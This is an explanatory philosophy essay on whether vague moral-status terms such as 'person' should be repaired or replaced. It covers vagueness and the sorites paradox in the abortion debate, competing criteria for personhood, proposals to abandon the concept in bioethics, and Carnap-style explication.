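# Replacing vague moral-status terms such as "person"

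## What "person" and "moral patient" mean, and why their edges are unclear

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. A vase has no moral status, so someone who smashes it may wrong its owner but not the vase. Most people think a dog does have moral status, because someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog itself. "Person" is the best-known word for sorting beings by moral status, and people usually keep it for those with the fullest protection. The word has no clear boundary. Two people can agree on every fact about a fetus or a chimpanzee and still disagree about whether it is a person. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have argued over whether to define the word better, replace it or do without it.

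A moral patient is a being with moral status. In *Kantian Responsibility and the Self*, McDonald contrasts moral patients, to whom others owe moral consideration, with moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do. An ordinary adult is both, while a baby is only a patient. There may be far more moral patients than persons. In *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*, Beauchamp (1999) argues that the capacity to suffer is enough for some moral standing, even in a creature without language or moral judgement. If so, a mouse is a moral patient, and its interests could sometimes outweigh a scientist's right to experiment on it. Calling the mouse a person in the moral sense would be a much stronger claim, because it would imply that the mouse has the full moral standing of an ordinary human adult.

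### The descriptive, moral and legal senses

"Person" comes from the Latin *persona*, which meant an actor's mask and later a character or social role. According to DeGrazia's *Human Identity and Bioethics*, the Romans came to use the word for someone with legal rights, which excluded slaves, and the Stoics and Christians widened it to anyone with moral value. The modern concept is psychological. The philosopher John Locke defined a person in the 1690s as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places.

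All these uses survive. In the legal sense a person is whatever can hold rights and duties in law. In the descriptive sense it is a being with certain mental capacities, roughly Locke's. In the moral sense it is a being with full moral standing. A healthy adult in a modern state is a person in every sense, which is why the differences are easy to miss, but there are plenty of beings for which they matter:

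- A Roman slave could think and reflect as well as any citizen, and had the same moral claims, but was not a person in law.
- Most people give a newborn full moral standing, although it cannot reason or think of itself as lasting through time.
- A river can be a person in law, as New Zealand's Whanganui has been since 2017, without having a mind.
- Beauchamp imagines a being that is rational, purposeful and self-conscious but has no moral motives, such as an evil demon or a computer. It meets the descriptive definition. For Beauchamp nothing follows about how to treat it until someone adds a separate moral principle, such as respect for persons.

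### A word that describes and prescribes

Few people use "person" with only one of these senses in mind. Leuenberger, in *Who Gets to Be a Person?*, classes it as a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. To call an act cruel, for example, is to say that it causes suffering and to condemn it. Similarly, to call a being a person is to credit it with certain capacities and to say how others should treat it. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, argued that anyone who admits that a being is a person has recognised its right to a place in the moral community, even if they then refuse to respect that right.

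DeGrazia is more cautious, suggesting that "person" may only describe, and may seem to carry moral weight because nearly everyone believes, as a matter of principle, that persons have moral status. In early work on abortion and infanticide, the philosopher Michael Tooley treated "person" as "a purely moral concept, free of all descriptive content", but by 1983 he had decided that it was better to treat it as purely descriptive.

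Which account of the meaning is right hardly matters in practice, because listeners hear the moral claim anyway. Some philosophers have defined "person" by capacities that people with dementia lose, then added that this doesn't affect their moral status. Leuenberger thinks this reassurance comes too late, because denying that someone is a person already does damage.

The moral weight of "person" also affects how people define it. Macklin (1983), in *Personhood in the Bioethics Literature*, surveyed a decade of proposals and found that writers' prior values determined their definitions. Religious opponents of abortion chose a standard that a fertilised egg can meet, while Warren and Tooley chose one that a newborn fails. Macklin concluded that every definition proposed how to use the word rather than describing how it was already used. That seems right about fetuses but too strong about the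 word as a whole, because nobody in the debate doubts that a healthy adult is a person. The definitions become prescriptive only for cases outside this shared core.

### Borderline cases

A word is vague if it has borderline cases that no further information about the case would settle. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* uses the word "kitten" as an example. A day-old cat is clearly a kitten and a fifteen-year-old cat clearly is not, but a one-year-old cat is a borderline case. Learning its weight, bone density and exact age would not settle whether it is a kitten.

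A cat show that needs a firm rule could count all cats under nine months as kittens, which excludes Cornelius, or all cats under eighteen months, which includes him. Each rule is a precisification of "kitten", meaning one admissible way of making the vague word exact. Ordinary usage makes a range of limits admissible, but not ten years, because that would include cats that are clearly not kittens.

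Hard cases about persons often involve both vagueness and ignorance, which are different problems. DeGrazia thinks it uncertain whether any nonhuman animal is aware of its own mental states. That uncertainty is ignorance, and an experiment might resolve it. Whether a being needs such awareness to be a person is unclear because the term "person" is vague, so no experiment could settle it.

### How much, and of what?

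"Person" is vague in two ways. One is vagueness of degree: given that some capacity matters, how much of it is enough? Take reasoning. A cat that wants to go out, understands that the cat door leads outside and heads for it is reasoning in a simple way, as DeGrazia points out, and few people would call the cat a person. Somewhere between the cat and the adult who fills in a tax return there is enough reasoning, and nothing marks the spot. Beauchamp notes the price of choosing one. A high line shuts out many humans whom everyone regards as persons, and a low line lets in some animals. (Because a fetus develops so gradually, it also gives rise to the sorites paradox, in which many tiny steps lead from a clear case to its opposite.)

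The other is vagueness about which capacities count at all, or vagueness of criteria. Dougherty describes a man called Jones who has some but not all of the capacities of a typical morally responsible person, which might include rationality, self-governance and the ability to act on ethical reasons. Suppose Jones has the first two in full and lacks the third entirely. Although there is no question about how much of a capacity is enough, he is still a borderline case because it is unsettled whether the third is required.

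Even a single item on the list can have this problem. DeGrazia argues that self-awareness comes in kinds as well as degrees. Cats are aware of their own bodies as distinct from their surroundings. Vervet monkeys also understand their position in a group and the consequences of overstepping it. Humans can also observe their own thoughts. DeGrazia thinks it would be arbitrary to treat this last kind as the mark of a person. The word "capacity" is ambiguous too. A sleeping adult has the capacity to reason in the sense of having an ability they aren't using. A fetus has it only in the sense that its nature is to develop such an ability, and anyone who accepts that second sense makes the fetus a person just by how they define "capacity".

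### Two lists from the 1970s

In 1972 the American ethicist Joseph Fletcher tried to settle the matter for medicine with a list of fifteen positive and five negative items, in an article called *Indicators of Humanhood*. Macklin gives the headings as Fletcher reprinted them in 1979. The positive ones are minimum intelligence, self-awareness, self-control, a sense of time, a sense of futurity, a sense of the past, the capability to relate to others, concern for others, communication, control of existence, curiosity, change and changeability, balance of rationality and feeling, idiosyncrasy, and neocortical function (activity in the outer part of the brain on which thought depends). The negative ones are that man is not opposed to the artificial, not essentially parental, not essentially sexual, not a bundle of rights, and not a worshipper.

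Fletcher dealt with vagueness of degree by stipulating cutoffs. A human who scores below 40 on a standard IQ test is "questionably a person", and one who scores below 20 is not a person. Ware (2009), a theologian who rejects the whole approach, complains in *Human Personhood* that Fletcher never explained where the twenty items or the minimum levels came from. The complaint is fair, since it is unclear why the list includes curiosity but not humour, and Fletcher's later revision supports it. Two years later, Fletcher cut the list to four candidates (neocortical function, self-consciousness, the ability to relate to others, and happiness) and called the first the key, because the others are impossible without it. But that shows only that humans need a working neocortex to have the other traits, not which of those traits make a being a person.

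Warren began from an imaginary case. A space traveller lands on an unknown planet, meets creatures unlike any on Earth and has to decide whether they are people with full rights or a possible source of food. What should the traveller look for? Warren proposed five traits:

1. consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain;
2. reasoning, meaning a developed capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems;
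3. self-motivated activity, fairly independent of genetic or outside control;
4. the capacity to communicate messages on indefinitely many topics;
5. self-concepts and self-awareness.

Warren did not require a person to have all five traits, and thought that the first two might be enough and that the first three quite probably are. The argument about abortion needed only the weaker claim that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person, and Warren held that a fetus at any stage has none. But Warren later granted that a fetus of seven or eight months can apparently feel pain and may have a rudimentary consciousness, which is a good part of the first trait, and this again raises the question of how much of a trait a being needs.

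Both lists include self-awareness and communication, and both make it hard for a newborn to qualify, but they differ on machines. Warren wrote that people of the next century should be ready to accept advanced, self-aware robots as persons "in the fullest sense". A robot has no neocortex, so it could never qualify under Fletcher's criterion, taken literally. Warren and Fletcher could agree on everything a robot can do and still disagree about whether it is a person, and adjusting a threshold would not resolve the disagreement.

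It is also unclear whether a list should contain only mental traits. Sapontzis (1981) observed that in everyday life people go by bodily shape at least as much as by behaviour. An adult dog acts more intelligently than a human infant, yet people count the infant as a person and not the dog. DeGrazia in effect replies that E.T., Mr Spock and God all strike people as persons, though none is human. Both have a point about how people talk. When Tooley surveyed the field in *Personhood* (1998), the positions still under discussion included that consciousness is sufficient for being a person and that self-consciousness, the capacity for thought or moral agency is necessary.

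### English's cluster

There may be no agreed list because no correct list exists. English (1975), in *Abortion and the Concept of a Person*, argued that "person" stands for a cluster of features. Some are biological, such as human descent, a head and hands, and the ability to eat and sleep. Others are psychological, such as perception, a concept of oneself, and the ability to joke or be angry. There are also rational abilities (learning from experience, giving up something now for a greater gain later), social ones (sympathising, working in groups), and legal features such as owning property, being able to sue, and having a name. Persons typically have most of these features, but someone irrational is still a person, and an advanced robot might have most of them without being one.

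The concept of a person has no core of necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning no set of features that all persons and only persons have. English allows that some single conditions are necessary or sufficient, as being a US senator is sufficient, but these don't help with the hard cases. She compares "person" with "game", which Ludwig Wittgenstein thought impossible to define in this way because chess, football and solitaire resemble one another in many respects without all sharing one essence. A fetus has a few of the features of a person but not many, so it falls in the penumbra, where the concept doesn't determine whether something is a person.

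This account fits the way people use the word better than either list does, and DeGrazia reaches a similar view with a shorter set of traits. But some of English's items, such as being counted in the census, are things that happen to a being because others already treat it as a person, so they cannot help anyone decide whether to treat it as one. A cluster also leaves both kinds of vagueness in place, since a being must have "enough" of the features and nobody has said how much each one counts.

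Jane English concluded that the concept of a person cannot settle the abortion debate. Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller went further and called the concept incoherent because it is vague. McBrayer rejects that charge in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*. More usefully, DeGrazia argues that it is pointless to sharpen "person" in the hope of capturing what everyone already means by it, but that anyone may stipulate a sharper meaning for a particular purpose.

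Replacing a vague term such as "person" is a form of conceptual engineering, which assesses, redesigns and replaces concepts rather than describing the ones people already have. The result is a successor term, a new or redefined word that serves some or all of the old word's purposes. Conceptual engineering can also mean abandoning a concept, as when Blumenthal-Barby, in *The End of Personhood*, urges bioethicists to drop personhood and ask directly how they ought to treat a being and why.

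### Eight cases

Any proposed successor has to deal with beings like these.

| Case | Why it is easy or hard |
|---|---|
| A healthy adult | A person in every sense. A definition that leaves this case out is wrong. |
| A newborn | Feels pain but cannot reason or talk. Warren denied that it is a person and still thought that killing it is almost always wrong. |
| A patient in a permanent vegetative state | Has cycles of sleep and waking but no sign of awareness. Once had every capacity on the lists. |
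| A 12-week fetus | A living human organism that cannot reason or communicate, and may come to do both. |
| A chimpanzee | Feels, plans and lives in a complex society. DeGrazia counts three great apes with language training as persons; most people count none. |
| A brain organoid | A small cluster of human brain cells that scientists grow from stem cells. It has electrical activity but no behaviour from which to judge whether it feels anything. |
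| An AI agent that reasons about justice | Solves problems and discusses any topic, but may feel nothing at all. |
| A river that is a person in law | Has legal rights, and guardians to speak for it, but no mind. |

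## Deciding whether the old term needs replacing

Anyone dissatisfied with the word "person" can keep it despite its faults, define it better, or replace it. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the word, and its critics disagree about that. Some object that it is vague, while others would object even if everyone knew exactly what it applied to.

### A fetus, day by day

In 1998 the philosophers Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller argued that vagueness makes "person" useless in the abortion debate. Their argument rests on the ancient sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. It follows that even ten thousand grains are not a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to words with blurred boundaries, so it also arises for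 "bald", "tall" and "blue".

It also arises for "person". A pregnancy lasts about 266 days from conception, which gives a chain of small steps:

1. On day 0, the fertilised egg is not a person.
2. For every day, if the organism is not a person on that day, it is not a person on the next day either.
3. So it is not a person on day 266, when it is born.

Starting from the other end gives the opposite result: if a newborn is a person and one day never makes the difference, then the fertilised egg was a person too. Readers who agree with Warren that a newborn is not a person can start from an adult instead, which adds several thousand days but doesn't change the argument. Secular Pro-Life's *The Sorites Paradox as it Pertains to Personhood* recounts that Kerckhove and Waller started from a 21-year-old and moved in steps of one second, which makes it even harder to believe that any single step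 matters.

Kerckhove and Waller built a general argument on this puzzle. McBrayer reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. A term is useful for settling moral questions only if it is precise or the sorites paradox has a solution.
2. "Person" is not precise.
3. The sorites paradox has no solution.
4. So "person" is useless for settling moral questions.
5. If it is useless for that, it is irrelevant to the abortion debate.
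6. So it is irrelevant to the abortion debate.

A solution here means a good explanation of which premise is false or why the conclusion does not follow. Without one, the same fetus both is and is not a person. Kerckhove and Waller thought that a term with such results is incoherent, and they gave this as support for the first premise.

To support the second premise, they pointed out that competent speakers disagree about when the word applies, and they argued that no definition would help. If the definition uses a physical property, such as the number of cells, the property changes gradually and a new sorites series begins. Viability has the further problem that it comes earlier as medicine improves. If the definition uses something non-physical, such as human dignity, nobody can check empirically whether a fetus has it. To support the third premise, they examined the main theories of vagueness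 and rejected each one. They concluded that a rational debate about abortion has to move away from arguments about the fetus.

### Useful words that are vague

The first premise is false, as McBrayer shows with everyday examples. "Abuse" is vague. If a certain number of cruel remarks to a child is not abuse, one more hardly seems to make it abuse, and by sorites reasoning no number ever would. "Reckless driving" is vague in the same way about speed, and "competence" about mental development. Philosophers have no agreed solution to the paradox, but people use all three terms to make moral decisions, and often make them well.

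Kerckhove and Waller's position would also rule out much more than persons. If vagueness makes a term incoherent, then nothing is red, tall or fast. They tried to save tables, books and cars by saying that people can stipulate definitions for these without ethical worries. McBrayer replies that if stipulation removes the logical problem for books, it also removes it for persons. Kerckhove and Waller are right that a careless definition of "person" could lead to deaths, unlike a careless definition of "book". That is a reason to define "person" carefully, but it doesn't make the word incoherent.

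The third premise is doubtful too. At least three well-developed theories of vagueness block the paradox, each in a different way and with different practical implications for the fetus.

In **degree theory**, "this is a person" can be partly true, with a value from 0 to 1. Suppose the value is 0 at conception and rises evenly to 1 at birth, 266 days later. Each day then adds about 0.004. On a standard rule for "if" sentences, the claim that a fetus that is not a person today will not be one tomorrow is about 0.996 true. Relying on this claim once introduces little error, but relying on it 266 times in a row leads from a true statement to a false one.

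The philosopher Norman Gillespie proposed in 1977 that the right to life strengthens in the same gradual way, so that a late abortion needs a much better reason than an early one. Kerckhove and Waller objected that someone would still have to decide whether to give rights to a being that is a person to degree 0.5, or 0.01. McBrayer considers this objection unfair, since rights need not be all or nothing. The objection is only partly unfair, because a doctor must either perform an abortion or refuse, so somebody has to decide how strong the right must be to outweigh the woman's reasons.

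According to **epistemicism**, there is an exact day on which the fetus becomes a person, but nobody can know which. The day-by-day premise is false for that day. McBrayer compares the situation to owning a derelict building that is empty all winter and occupied all summer, with people arriving on some unknown day in spring. A decent owner who wants to demolish the building does it in winter, because a spring demolition risks killing someone. Similarly, if a fetus is clearly not a person in the first three months and clearly is one in the last three, the months between call for caution. But the comparison overlooks that the owner loses very little by demolishing early, while a woman who learns of a serious problem in the fifth month may lose a great deal by not having an abortion.

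Supervaluationism considers every admissible precisification of "person", meaning every acceptable way of making the term precise. A fetus is a person if it counts as one on all of them, and is not a person if it counts as one on none. If it counts as one on only some, there is no fact of the matter. Each precisification makes the day-by-day premise false on some day, but the day varies, which is why nobody can name it. McBrayer suggests that proportions might matter morally, so that a being that counts as a person on 500 precisifications out of 1,000 has more moral standing than one that counts on only one. But this requires a list of the admissible precisifications, and McBrayer admits that nobody has a satisfying account of what belongs on it. If both conception and birth are admissible starting points, a fetus is a borderline case throughout pregnancy.

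Philosophers have serious objections to all three theories. Degree theory, for example, allows "it is a person and it is not a person" to be half true. But under all three, the clear cases stay clear, which is enough to defend "person" against the charge of incoherence.

The word may still be of little use in the abortion debate. "Abuse" is useful to social workers because many of the cases they see are clear. The abortion debate is only about embryos and fetuses, and if most of those are borderline cases, it helps little to know that a healthy adult is a person and a grain of sand is not. Kerckhove and Waller's charge is right to that extent. How useful a vague term is for a particular job depends on how many of the cases in that job are borderline.

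Vagueness also makes it hard to treat like cases alike. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires trials to take place "within a reasonable time". If a series of otherwise identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the one before, at some point a court will try one defendant and dismiss the case against the next. A fixed limit would make the law more predictable, but Endicott points out that it could be arbitrary in another way, because a complicated fraud and a simple theft need different amounts of time. A precise rule therefore helps only if the line it draws follows the reasons for having the rule.

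### Sorites arguments against abortion

Opponents of abortion have used the same kind of reasoning. They argue that if abortion is permissible on one day of pregnancy, it must be permissible on the next, and so on until the day before birth. Since that is absurd, they conclude that it was never permissible. This argument rejects the starting point and keeps the principle that one day never makes a difference. Asgeirsson explains that it fails because anyone who treats one sorites series this way has to treat them all this way, and will end up concluding that nothing at all is permissible.

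Secular Pro-Life, which opposes abortion, agrees that pushing the line back from birth one day at a time is a fallacy. It bases personhood on having a human nature, which it says does not come in degrees, and offers human DNA as an alternative for readers who distrust talk of natures. This would avoid the sorites problem, at least after fertilisation, which itself takes about a day.

But an exact boundary is easy to draw. "Weighs more than a kilogram" is nearly exact too, and nobody thinks it marks the start of moral status. A skin cell has human DNA but is not a person, so Secular Pro-Life has to say that only whole organisms count. It then has to explain why whole human organisms matter before they can feel anything. Its critics want that explanation however sharp the boundary is.

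### Complaints that have nothing to do with vagueness

*The End of Personhood* drew 25 published commentaries when it appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in January 2024. In it, Blumenthal-Barby argues against the word on three grounds, none of which depends on its vagueness: arguments from personhood beg the question, people have used the concept to deny moral status to humans who have it, and it is a poor fit for the new beings bioethicists now have to think about.

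The question-begging arises when someone wants to know how to treat a patient, an embryo or a brain organoid. They assume that human persons matter, look for the features that make persons special, and then check how many of these the being in question has. Kramer explains in *Prospects for Engineering Personhood* that the concept of a person behaves like a prototype in such arguments. Just as people judge whether something is a robin-like bird by comparing it with a typical robin, bioethicists judge whether something is a person by comparing it with a healthy adult human, even though nobody has shown that this similarity is what matters.

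This objection to a common way of arguing is good but easy to overstate. Any theory of moral status has to start from some clear cases, and healthy adults are as clear a case as any. The mistake is to assume that whatever gives adults their moral status is the only thing that could give it to anyone.

The complaint about exclusion concerns people with severe brain injuries, advanced dementia and similar conditions. In a study Blumenthal-Barby helped run, families and health professionals caring for patients in a minimally conscious state found questions about personhood puzzling and offensive. She also cites the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, whose sister Carla died at 18 months. Lindemann writes that if anyone had asked her family whether Carla was a person, they would have said "of course" and pitied the questioner for being a philosopher.

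*Personhood and the Public's Definitions of a Human* (Evans 2024) reports a nationally representative US survey that gave people a long paragraph describing the view that certain capacities define a human. Only 12% agreed and another 3% strongly agreed. Respondents liked a biological definition better, and liked best of all the Christian view that God made humans in his image. When people named capacities of their own, these were mostly social, such as the ability to love and form friendships, whereas philosophers tend to list reasoning and self-awareness.

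The survey does show that a bioethicist who tells a family that their father is "no longer a person" will probably be misunderstood. A survey can't show that a definition is wrong, though, since most people might be mistaken about what gives a being moral status. Evans argues that academics who write for each other are free to defend unpopular ideas, but that those who advise hospitals and governments should work from the public's values, because they have more influence than an ordinary citizen.

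*The End of Personhood* lists several new beings in its abstract: brain organoids, artificial intelligence, uploaded minds, human-animal chimeras and embryos. An organoid has so little in common with a healthy adult that a laboratory is unlikely to learn anything about what it may do with the organoid by comparing the two.

### Asking the question directly

Bioethicists who adopted Blumenthal-Barby's proposal and asked directly how to treat a being would still need other concepts to find the answer. *The End of Personification* (van Till and Bunnik, 2024), which applies the proposal to organoids, explains how these concepts fit together. Interests and sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) help establish whether anyone can wrong the being, and respect helps establish what people owe it.

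When a patient is in a permanent vegetative state, a doctor following the old approach asks whether the patient is still a person, which insults the family whatever the answer. The new approach is to ask whether the patient can feel anything. If not, the patient seems to lack the interests that Blumenthal-Barby thinks moral status requires. But in a note to *The End of Personhood* she warns against drawing that conclusion, because doctors have been wrong in about 40% of the cases where they believed such a patient had no consciousness, and because the family's interests also matter. Asking about feeling works better here because it exposes a medical uncertainty that asking "is this a person?" tends to hide.

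Some of the old disagreements come back, however. Blumenthal-Barby discusses Tom, the humanlike robot in the film *I'm Your Man*, who makes decisions and has something like beliefs and desires. If Tom feels nothing when someone is cruel to him, she finds it hard to see how he has an interest in not being wronged. The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks that a conscious, rational robot with no feelings could still have interests, because others could frustrate its goals and plans. People used to have much the same dispute about whether such a robot is a person. Putting it in terms of interests makes the dispute clearer but no closer to a solution.

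Evans finds a similar problem with welfare subjectivity, another proposed substitute. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go well or badly for it, and on one version of the idea, beings with a richer mental life have more of what matters. This is again a capacity that humans have in different amounts and can lose. Evans suspects that Lindemann's family would have found it just as offensive as personhood. He thinks respect works better because people can respect a patient without first measuring what is left of their mind. But respect alone doesn't determine which beings deserve it, so it can't be used to sort beings as "person" was supposed to be.

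### Repairing the word

Kramer accepts Blumenthal-Barby's complaints about the concept of a person but concludes that bioethicists can redesign it. Kramer's first attempt defines a person as a "sentient being whose interests command respect". This definition combines the concepts that Blumenthal-Barby recommends under one familiar word. It also replaces the need to compare a being with a healthy adult, since anyone can look the definition up.

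The advantage of keeping the word "person" and redefining it is speed. Doctors and nurses have a lot to think about, and asking "is this a person?" is easier than working through three or four hard questions about interests, sentience and respect. Kramer admits that shortcuts can mislead, particularly when people don't notice they are taking one, which is why the new definition has to be public. Another worry is that the redefined word no longer refers to what people were arguing about. Kramer replies that the present concept is already flexible enough for campaigners to call great apes persons.

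More immediately, Kramer says that the definition covers patients in a vegetative state, but it requires sentience, which a permanently unaware patient lacks. Either the definition leaves these patients out or "sentient" has to mean something unusual. Kramer offers the definition only as an illustration, so someone could fix this. The phrase "command respect" would be harder to fix, because most of the difficulty is in deciding when it applies. A mouse is sentient, but a nurse who wants to know whether it is a person must first decide whether its interests command respect, and how much. The shortcut saves time only if somebody has already answered that question for mice. A hospital could answer it in advance for familiar kinds of patient, but nobody has answered it for organoids, so asking the single question about an organoid is no quicker than asking the four.

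Many African traditions offer an alternative to modeling personhood on the healthy, reasoning adult. In these traditions, people achieve personhood by degrees, through relationships and a shared way of life, and some accounts extend it to ecosystems. This avoids fixating on individual mental capacities, but it is less clearly an improvement for newborns, who have not had time to achieve personhood in this way.

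### What happens if bioethicists stop talking

Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, agrees that the philosophers' concept of a person can do harm at the bedside, and first considers a compromise in which bioethicists avoid the word with families but keep using it in journals. However, what philosophers write for each other eventually reaches hospital managers, politicians and newspapers, so the concept can still get into the clinic even if bioethicists avoid the word there. Matthews calls this the gap problem. Blumenthal-Barby's solution would be to stop using the word in theoretical work as well.

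Matthews thinks that dropping the term "person" would make things worse for people with dementia, because the most damaging ideas about them come from outside philosophy. Many people call dementia a "living death" or believe that a diagnosis means losing oneself. But Alzheimer's disease usually takes eight to ten years to reach its advanced stages, and people in the early stages keep almost all the capacities traditionally listed as making someone a person. If experts on personhood stop discussing it, nobody will be left to point this out in terms that answer the stigma, and others will keep using the word in the most harmful way.

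The psychologist Tom Kitwood and colleagues developed person-centred care to oppose treatment that assumed people with dementia had lost their personhood. Its supporters want carers to see each person as someone with a past, preferences and relationships. Matthews fears that carers will treat people with dementia like children if they think of them only as subjects whose welfare needs looking after. A resident who insists on choosing her own clothes may be no happier for it, but she is exercising a little agency, and "welfare" doesn't capture why that deserves respect.

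The law needs a concept of this kind too. When Alzheimer's has badly damaged someone's ability to make decisions, a court may appoint a guardian, and it has to judge which capacities they have lost. Matthews thinks the traditional concept of a person guides such judgements. This argument is weaker, since the court could assess the ability to understand and decide without using the word "person", and the ordinary legal term for that ability is "competence".

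Matthews and Evans also disagree about the facts. Matthews holds that most people think of healthy humans as persons in roughly the philosophers' sense, and therefore assume that dementia destroys personhood, but admits knowing of no clear study that tests this. Evans's survey suggests that few Americans accept the philosophers' definition when someone spells it out. Both could be partly right, because people can reject a definition on a questionnaire and still talk about an uncle with Alzheimer's as if he weren't in the room. In that case the stigma doesn't come from a theory, and neither redefining the word nor banning it would do much to reduce the stigma.

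### Dropping "moral status" as well

Anyone who gives up "person" is likely to fall back on "moral status", and some philosophers would drop that too. In *The Status of Moral Status* (2011), Sachs considers three things people might mean by the term and argues that other words would express each one more clearly.

Suppose someone says that a dog has moral status. They may mean only facts about the dog and its treatment, such as that it can suffer and that people should not hurt it for fun, and they could state those facts instead. If they mean that the dog has some property besides its capacity to suffer, they should say what that property is and why it matters. Or they may be expressing an attitude, such as a commitment to taking the dog's suffering seriously, which they could also state directly.

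The philosopher Oscar Horta reached the same conclusion in 2017, but paid more attention to the harm that the concept does. He finds the term "moral status" trivial and confusing when it only means that a being deserves moral consideration. At other times, people use it to justify giving more weight to the interests of some beings than to the equally strong interests of others, usually on the grounds that humans have special cognitive capacities. Horta argues that if those capacities were so valuable, exercising them ought to take priority over our own well-being, which hardly anyone believes. He also argues that if greater rational capacities bring higher status, there could be a "status monster", a being so far above humans that its interests would outweigh those of everyone else put together.

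The status monster is a strong objection to open-ended rankings, but it is no objection to using "moral status" only to say that a being matters for its own sake, without adding that some beings matter more. That use may be trivial, as Horta says, but it is convenient. It is quicker to ask whether organoids have moral status than to ask whether any way of treating an organoid would wrong the organoid itself, and a reader who knows the definition loses nothing. Sachs's advice is best taken as a check on the term. The term was harmless if the argument still works when a plainer statement replaces it; otherwise, the argument depended on something the writer had not defended.

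### Testing a complaint

These disputes suggest a simple way to test each complaint about a term. The first step is to imagine that everyone who uses or hears the word knows a clear definition of it. If that would resolve the complaint, the word only needs repair. If not, the second step is to imagine a different word used for the same purpose. If that would resolve the complaint, the word needs replacing. If neither change would, the complaint is about something other than the word.

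| Complaint about "person" | With a clear definition | With a different word | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mix up the descriptive, moral and legal senses | Disappears | | Repair: say which sense |
| It insults patients and their families | Remains, since they hear the everyday sense | Mostly disappears | Replace it in clinics |
| It lets people assume a moral conclusion they should argue for | Often remains | Disappears if the new word only describes | Replace it in arguments |
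| It takes the healthy adult as its model | May disappear | May disappear | Repair it, unless the old model keeps returning |
| It has borderline cases | Remains, unless the definition is exact | Usually remains | Choose a cut-off where a decision needs one |
| People disagree about what gives a being moral status | Remains | Remains | Argue about that |

Mixing up the senses of a term is the easiest fault to fix. A BMJ blog post, for instance, recommends distinguishing moral personhood from legal personhood. Writers can explain that New Zealand's Whanganui River is a person only in law without using a new word.

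Defining a term precisely does not stop it from insulting people who have not read the definition, so an insulting term may need to be replaced. Many doctors now call the "vegetative state" unresponsive wakefulness syndrome for this reason. A new name can acquire the bad associations of the old one, so the replacement may not last.

Replacements for "person" are almost always vague too. "Sentient" has borderline cases, as do "interest" and "respect". Even a rule to be cautious in borderline cases is vague, because someone must decide how much doubt calls for caution. Flanigan (2020), in *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, makes this point about rules of caution in general and suggests that such vagueness may be unavoidable. Flanigan also argues that a moral theory can rest on vague concepts without making them exact. A critic who would replace "person" only because it is vague should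 therefore name a term that is less vague in the cases that matter, and show that its boundary falls in a sensible place.

Whether to replace the word also depends on who else uses it. A hospital ethics committee could stop writing "person" in its reports and instead describe what each patient can feel, understand and want. A court has less freedom, because constitutions and statutes give rights to "persons", and judges have to decide who counts as one.

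## Specifying what a successor term must do

Someone replacing "person" should list what the new term must do before proposing a definition, and then reject any definition that fails one of those requirements. Writers who start with a definition and try it on a few cases tend to pick one that gives the verdicts they already wanted, as Macklin's survey showed.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1960 that we find "the particular functions of the unclear expression that make it worth troubling about", then devise a clear substitute that fills them. He called everything else about the old expression "don't-cares". Cappelen (2020) quotes this proposal in *Conceptual Engineering* as part of a general case for revising words. Cappelen argues that any word could have had a slightly different meaning, and that its present meaning came about in a messy way that nobody controlled, so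 it would be surprising if that meaning were the best available. For "person", the don't-cares probably include several items on English's list, such as having a name.

Requirements reflect values too. Anyone who writes "the term must cover newborns" has ruled out Warren's definition from the start. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, cites several writers who make the same point about definitions, including the philosopher Charles Stevenson, who wrote that "to choose a definition is to plead a cause". Writing the requirements down doesn't make them neutral, but it lets critics see which ones they object to. Warren could reject the requirement about newborns and still use the rest.

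### Carnap's four conditions

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave this kind of project its classic form in 1950. Carnap called it explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that works better for some purpose. A good replacement meets four conditions:

1. Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed large differences.
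2. Exactness: precise rules govern its use and connect it with other precise concepts.
3. Fruitfulness: it helps people to formulate many general laws.
4. Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three conditions allow.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". Thomasson (2021) explains in *Conceptual engineering* that the word once covered sea creatures in general, which made it nearly useless for biological generalisations. Biologists now use it only for cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates with gills. This meaning is somewhat less similar to the old one, but it lets anyone who learns that an animal is a fish infer how it breathes and a good deal about how it reproduces.

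The trade-off is much worse for "person". Fletcher's IQ cut-off is simple and nearly exact, but newborns, whom most people are sure are persons, cannot take an IQ test. Jane English's cluster of features stays close to ordinary usage but is neither exact nor simple. Secular Pro-Life's test, which counts any whole organism with human DNA as a person, is simple, nearly exact, and close to ordinary usage for everyone already born. It is weak on fruitfulness, since it is unclear what follows from it about how to treat anyone.

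It is also unclear what fruitfulness would mean for a moral term. Carnap was thinking of scientific laws and logical theorems, and nobody uses "person" mainly to make predictions. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, suggests a broader reading, on which a concept is fruitful if it figures in many interesting and useful claims, or more generally if it can play useful roles. For a moral term, these would be true general claims about how to treat the beings it covers. "Sentient being" is useful for claims about cruelty but poorly suited to claims about voting, while "competent adult" works for consent but is no help with babies. Each candidate is fruitful for some purposes, so nobody can rate them until they have settled what the term is for. Carnap could skip that step with "fish" because scientists had already settled what they needed the term for.

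### The charge of changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that explication could not solve philosophical problems. In his view, these problems arise from everyday concepts, and replacing such a concept with an exact scientific one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a family asks whether their unconscious father is still a person. A consultant defines a person as a human with a working neocortex, orders a scan and reports that the father isn't one. The family now know about his neocortex, but they had asked because they wanted to know whether anyone was still there to whom they owed something.

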